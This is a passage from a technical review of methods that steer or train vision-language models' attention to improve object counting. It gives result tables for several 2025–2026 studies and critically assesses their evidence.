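Only the last method favours the red mugs over the plate, because the others change the weights of referents and distractors by the same factor. The prompt in the experiment asked the models to count all the objects, so none of them were distractors and the object masks were suitable. The results therefore show whether favouring objects over background helps, but they don't test the effect of favouring red mugs over a red plate.

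Increasing attention to the right objects could still make a count wrong. The earlier toy model estimates the number of mugs from their share of the attention, so doubling the weights of three mugs has the same effect as adding three more.

### Reweighting attention in counting tests

Sengupta and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B, on synthetic pictures of up to 50 objects on textured backgrounds. They also used photographs from FSC-147, a counting dataset. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the last three rows, applying the object masks includes halving the background.

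| Method | Qwen, synthetic | Kimi, synthetic | Qwen, photographs | Kimi, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 32 | 22 | 16 |
| Amplify | 7 | 16 | 23 | 20 |
| Suppress | 10 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Focus | 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Balance | 34 | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Object masks, early layers | 36 | 29 | 20 | 18 |
| Object masks, middle layers | 10 | 24 | 12 | 16 |
| Object masks, late layers | 35 | 30 | 26 | 14 |

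Doubling attention to the whole image reduced Qwen's accuracy on the synthetic pictures from 33 to 7 per cent, so its main problem cannot have been too little attention to the image overall. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that object masks are the critical factor in a reliable improvement. Their results only partly support this, because masks in the middle layers badly harmed Qwen's performance, and masks in any group of layers lowered Kimi's accuracy on the synthetic pictures.

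On those pictures too, Qwen did better with another method than with masks. Reducing attention to the whole image in early layers and increasing it in late ones gave 37 per cent accuracy, without any information about where the objects were. For the photographs, the reported accuracies are consistent with a total of about 50 answers, which suggests that the rise from 22 to 26 per cent came from two more correct answers.

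Some of the methods may have made the models' counts larger or smaller without helping them count. Suppressing attention to the image reduced Kimi's average error from 14 to 9 per cent of the true number, but also made exact answers less common. With focus, Kimi's error averaged 124 per cent on pictures with 20 to 30 objects. An undercount cannot be wrong by more than 100 per cent, so some of its counts must have been more than twice the true number.

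The results for an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fit the same idea. Amplifying attention raised its accuracy from 9 to 22 per cent for 30 to 40 objects, but lowered it from 61 to 52 per cent for fewer than 10. This could happen if the model normally counted too few objects in crowded pictures and the amplification raised all its counts. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen2.5-VL as usually counting too few, but its formula for the error has the opposite sign, so this explanation is uncertain.

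### A minimum share for the image

Training can also increase attention to the image. Le, Irawan and Vo (2026), in *Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs*, found that the image received an average of only about 10.7 per cent of the attention in the models they examined. Their method, Modality Attention Share (MAS), adds a penalty during training if the image's share falls below a minimum τ while the model writes its answer:

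$$\text{MAS}=\frac{\text{attention on visual tokens}}{\text{attention on visual and text tokens}}\qquad\qquad L=\max(0,\ \tau-\text{MAS})$$

The researchers set τ to 0.4, so a share of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.3, and a share of 0.4 or more gives none. The penalty does not depend on where in the image the attention falls, so a model could avoid the penalty by attending to the window or to an attention sink.

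They trained three models to count, with and without the penalty. Each cell below shows the percentage accuracy after ordinary training, followed by the accuracy after training with the penalty.

| Model | Circles | Photographs, validation set | Photographs, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis 2.5 | 84.9 → 85.2 | 17.5 → 17.7 | 16.6 → 16.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 18.2 → 30.4 | 20.3 → 18.2 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 63.1 → 53.7 | 16.9 → 17.7 | 14.4 → 14.9 |

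In their introduction, Le and colleagues describe a consistent gain of up to 1 per cent, but five of these nine scores rose and four fell. Qwen3-VL improved on circles, but it had scored 48.1 per cent before any of this training, so the penalty only reduced the damage that ordinary training had done. The researchers conclude that models need help with where to attend as well as how much.

### Boosting the parts to be counted

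In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) directed model attention to the things the question asked about. Their dataset contains 554 pairs of generated images. One image in each pair shows a familiar subject with its usual parts, and the other shows the same subject with a different number of one part, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels.

Sixteen models averaged 91.6 per cent on the ordinary images and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. People scored 97.5 per cent on the altered images. In about three quarters of their errors on these images, the models gave the usual number. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models seem to have recalled the usual number after recognising the subject in the picture.

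When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly on an altered image, it gave the counted parts 35 per cent more attention than when it answered incorrectly. The difference was 20 per cent for Gemma-3-4B. Since this is only a correlation, the researchers then tested the effect of attention directly by changing the scores *z* from which the model computes its attention weights:

$$\tilde z_{ij}=\begin{cases} z_{ij}+\ln\alpha & \text{if } j \text{ covers the counted parts}\\ z_{ij}+\ln\beta & \text{if } j \text{ covers the rest of the image}\end{cases}$$

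Adding ln α to a score multiplies the weight by α before the weights are rescaled. The researchers applied the change to the 5, 7 or 10 per cent of heads that most favoured the counted parts. They set α to 2 or 3, and β to either 1, which leaves the rest of the image unchanged, or 0, which hides it from those heads. These choices gave 12 settings.

With the best setting for each of 14 open-weight models, accuracy on the altered images rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The gains ranged from 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B to 5.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The share of answers giving the usual number fell by 4.0 points, so other wrong answers became slightly more common.

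These gains are probably overestimates, because choosing the best of 12 settings favours lucky results. If none of the settings helped, but each independently switched 55 of the 554 answers between right and wrong at random, the best one would still show a gain of about 2 points on average. The actual settings resemble one another, so the effect of chance is probably smaller. Alzahrani and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound.

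Simpler changes worked at least as well. Warning the models that some images were altered and telling them to count only what they saw raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points across all 16 models. Blurring everything except the counted parts had the same effect. The warning did not tell the models where to look, whereas the attention boost relied on boxes that people had drawn around the right parts.

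Attending to the right place may also help little when a part is missing. The models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the images with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36 per cent of those with parts added. If a dog is missing a leg, a boost can increase attention to the three that remain, but the image has no fourth leg to attend to.

*CounterCount* tests whether models rely on what they know about a subject, and its questions rarely require them to exclude a similar object, or distractor. If a car has an extra wheel, for example, the model should count it. The results therefore don't show how much the same boost would help a model that had counted a red plate as a mug.

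### Attending to what the model writes about

A researcher can also let the model's own words determine the target. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* introduces a training method called Self-Saliency that does this. If the model writes "There is a plate beside the mugs" in its reasoning trace, a separate program locates the plate and the mugs. Training then rewards the model for attending to those regions as it writes the sentence. The score for a step *s* is

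$$\phi(s)=\frac{\text{average attention on the patches in the described regions}}{\text{highest attention on any patch in the image}}$$

Suppose the described patches receive an average attention of 0.02 and the patch with the most attention, in a corner of the image, receives 0.20. The score is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. Doubling the attention on the described patches would double the score, but so would halving the attention on the corner patch. The model could also raise its score by describing regions it already attends to.

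The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B in several ways and averaged its scores over 25 benchmarks, none of which is mainly about counting.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 |
| Rewards for correct answers and format | 63.5 |
| The same, plus attention to regions described in the trace | 64.3 |
| The same, plus attention to regions named in the question | 63.3 |
| The same, plus attention to a fixed rectangle in the centre | 63.4 |

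Training with Self-Saliency's attention reward raised the average score by 0.8 points over training without it, with gains on 16 benchmarks and losses on 9. The largest gain was on SalBench, which tests whether models notice obvious visual features, where the score rose from 59.8 to 64.7. On HallusionBench, which tests for invented content and visual illusions, the score fell from 57.1 to 55.7.

The model earned the reward mostly by changing what it wrote. Its responses shrank from an average of 230 tokens to 150 and described larger regions. To test whether its attention had also changed, the researchers gave the model the same 200 traces before and after training. In the two heads used to calculate the reward, the share of attention on the described regions was 0.462 both times. The average for all heads in that layer rose only from 0.612 to 0.621. A model trained this way might write a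 trace about the mugs that better matches its attention map while still attending to the same mugs.

The researchers also measured how strongly attention favours the border of the image. In the table, a value above 1 means an area received more attention than expected for its size. For the regions that people marked as relevant, the value shows how common they were in each area.

| Source | Border | Rest of the image | Highest patch |
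|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64, in a corner |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29, in a corner |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79, in a corner |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86, in a corner |
| Regions people marked as relevant | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87, away from the border |

Self-Saliency reduced attention to the corners in the two selected heads, but most of that attention moved to other parts of the border and only a little to the centre. The method might therefore have helped just by reducing attention to the corners. The version with a rectangle in the centre tested this, since it also rewarded the model for moving attention away from the corners. It did no better than training without any attention reward.

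That comparison is the closest any of these four recent studies comes to the test by Shrestha and colleagues. It is weaker because relevant objects are usually in the centre, so the rectangle will often have covered some of them. A stricter version would reward attention to everything the trace did not describe. The studies by Sengupta, Le and Alzahrani and their colleagues do not report a test that boosted attention to an irrelevant region of similar size, so it remains unclear how much of their gains came from attending to the right place.

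Rewarding attention to the regions named in the question did not help either, although those regions would often include the referents. Two earlier training methods gave similar results when the researchers applied them to the same model. Saliency-R1, which uses boxes drawn by people, averaged 63.6, and EASE, which uses a language model to choose the important phrases, averaged 62.9. Both might have scored higher with their original developers' settings, but none of these ways of choosing the right regions in advance clearly improved on rewarding correct answers.

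### Correct attention with a wrong answer

Moving a model's attention to the right objects can help only if it was not already attending to them. Both *Seeing but Not Believing* and Zhang and colleagues' tests with small text showed that models sometimes attend to the right region and still answer wrongly.

Similarly, when Sengupta and colleagues added details of the objects' texture, colour and shape to a counting prompt, attention overlapped more with the objects. But with the most detailed prompt, Kimi-VL's accuracy fell from 27 to 23 per cent, and its average error rose from 8 to 17 per cent of the true number. Attention patterns were also similar for pictures with fewer than 10 objects and those with more than 30, although the errors were much larger in the crowded pictures.

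One possible reason is that visual tokens lose detail as the language model processes them. Le and colleagues trained small object detectors on the tokens' vectors at different points in each model. In Qwen3-VL, the detector's average precision, which is 1 for perfect detection, fell from 0.705 at the projector to 0.372 inside the language model. The information may still have been there in a form the detector could not use, but if it was lost, more attention to those tokens would not restore it.

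The model can also go wrong when it states the number. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly for 99 per cent of Le and colleagues' pictures with two shapes, 20 per cent of those with 12 and none of those with 11. Eleven shapes are no harder to see than 12, so the model must have had some difficulty with the number itself, which more attention to the shapes would probably not remove.

For the mug photograph, removing all the distractors, as in the earlier test, can show in advance whether moving attention away from them could correct the answer.
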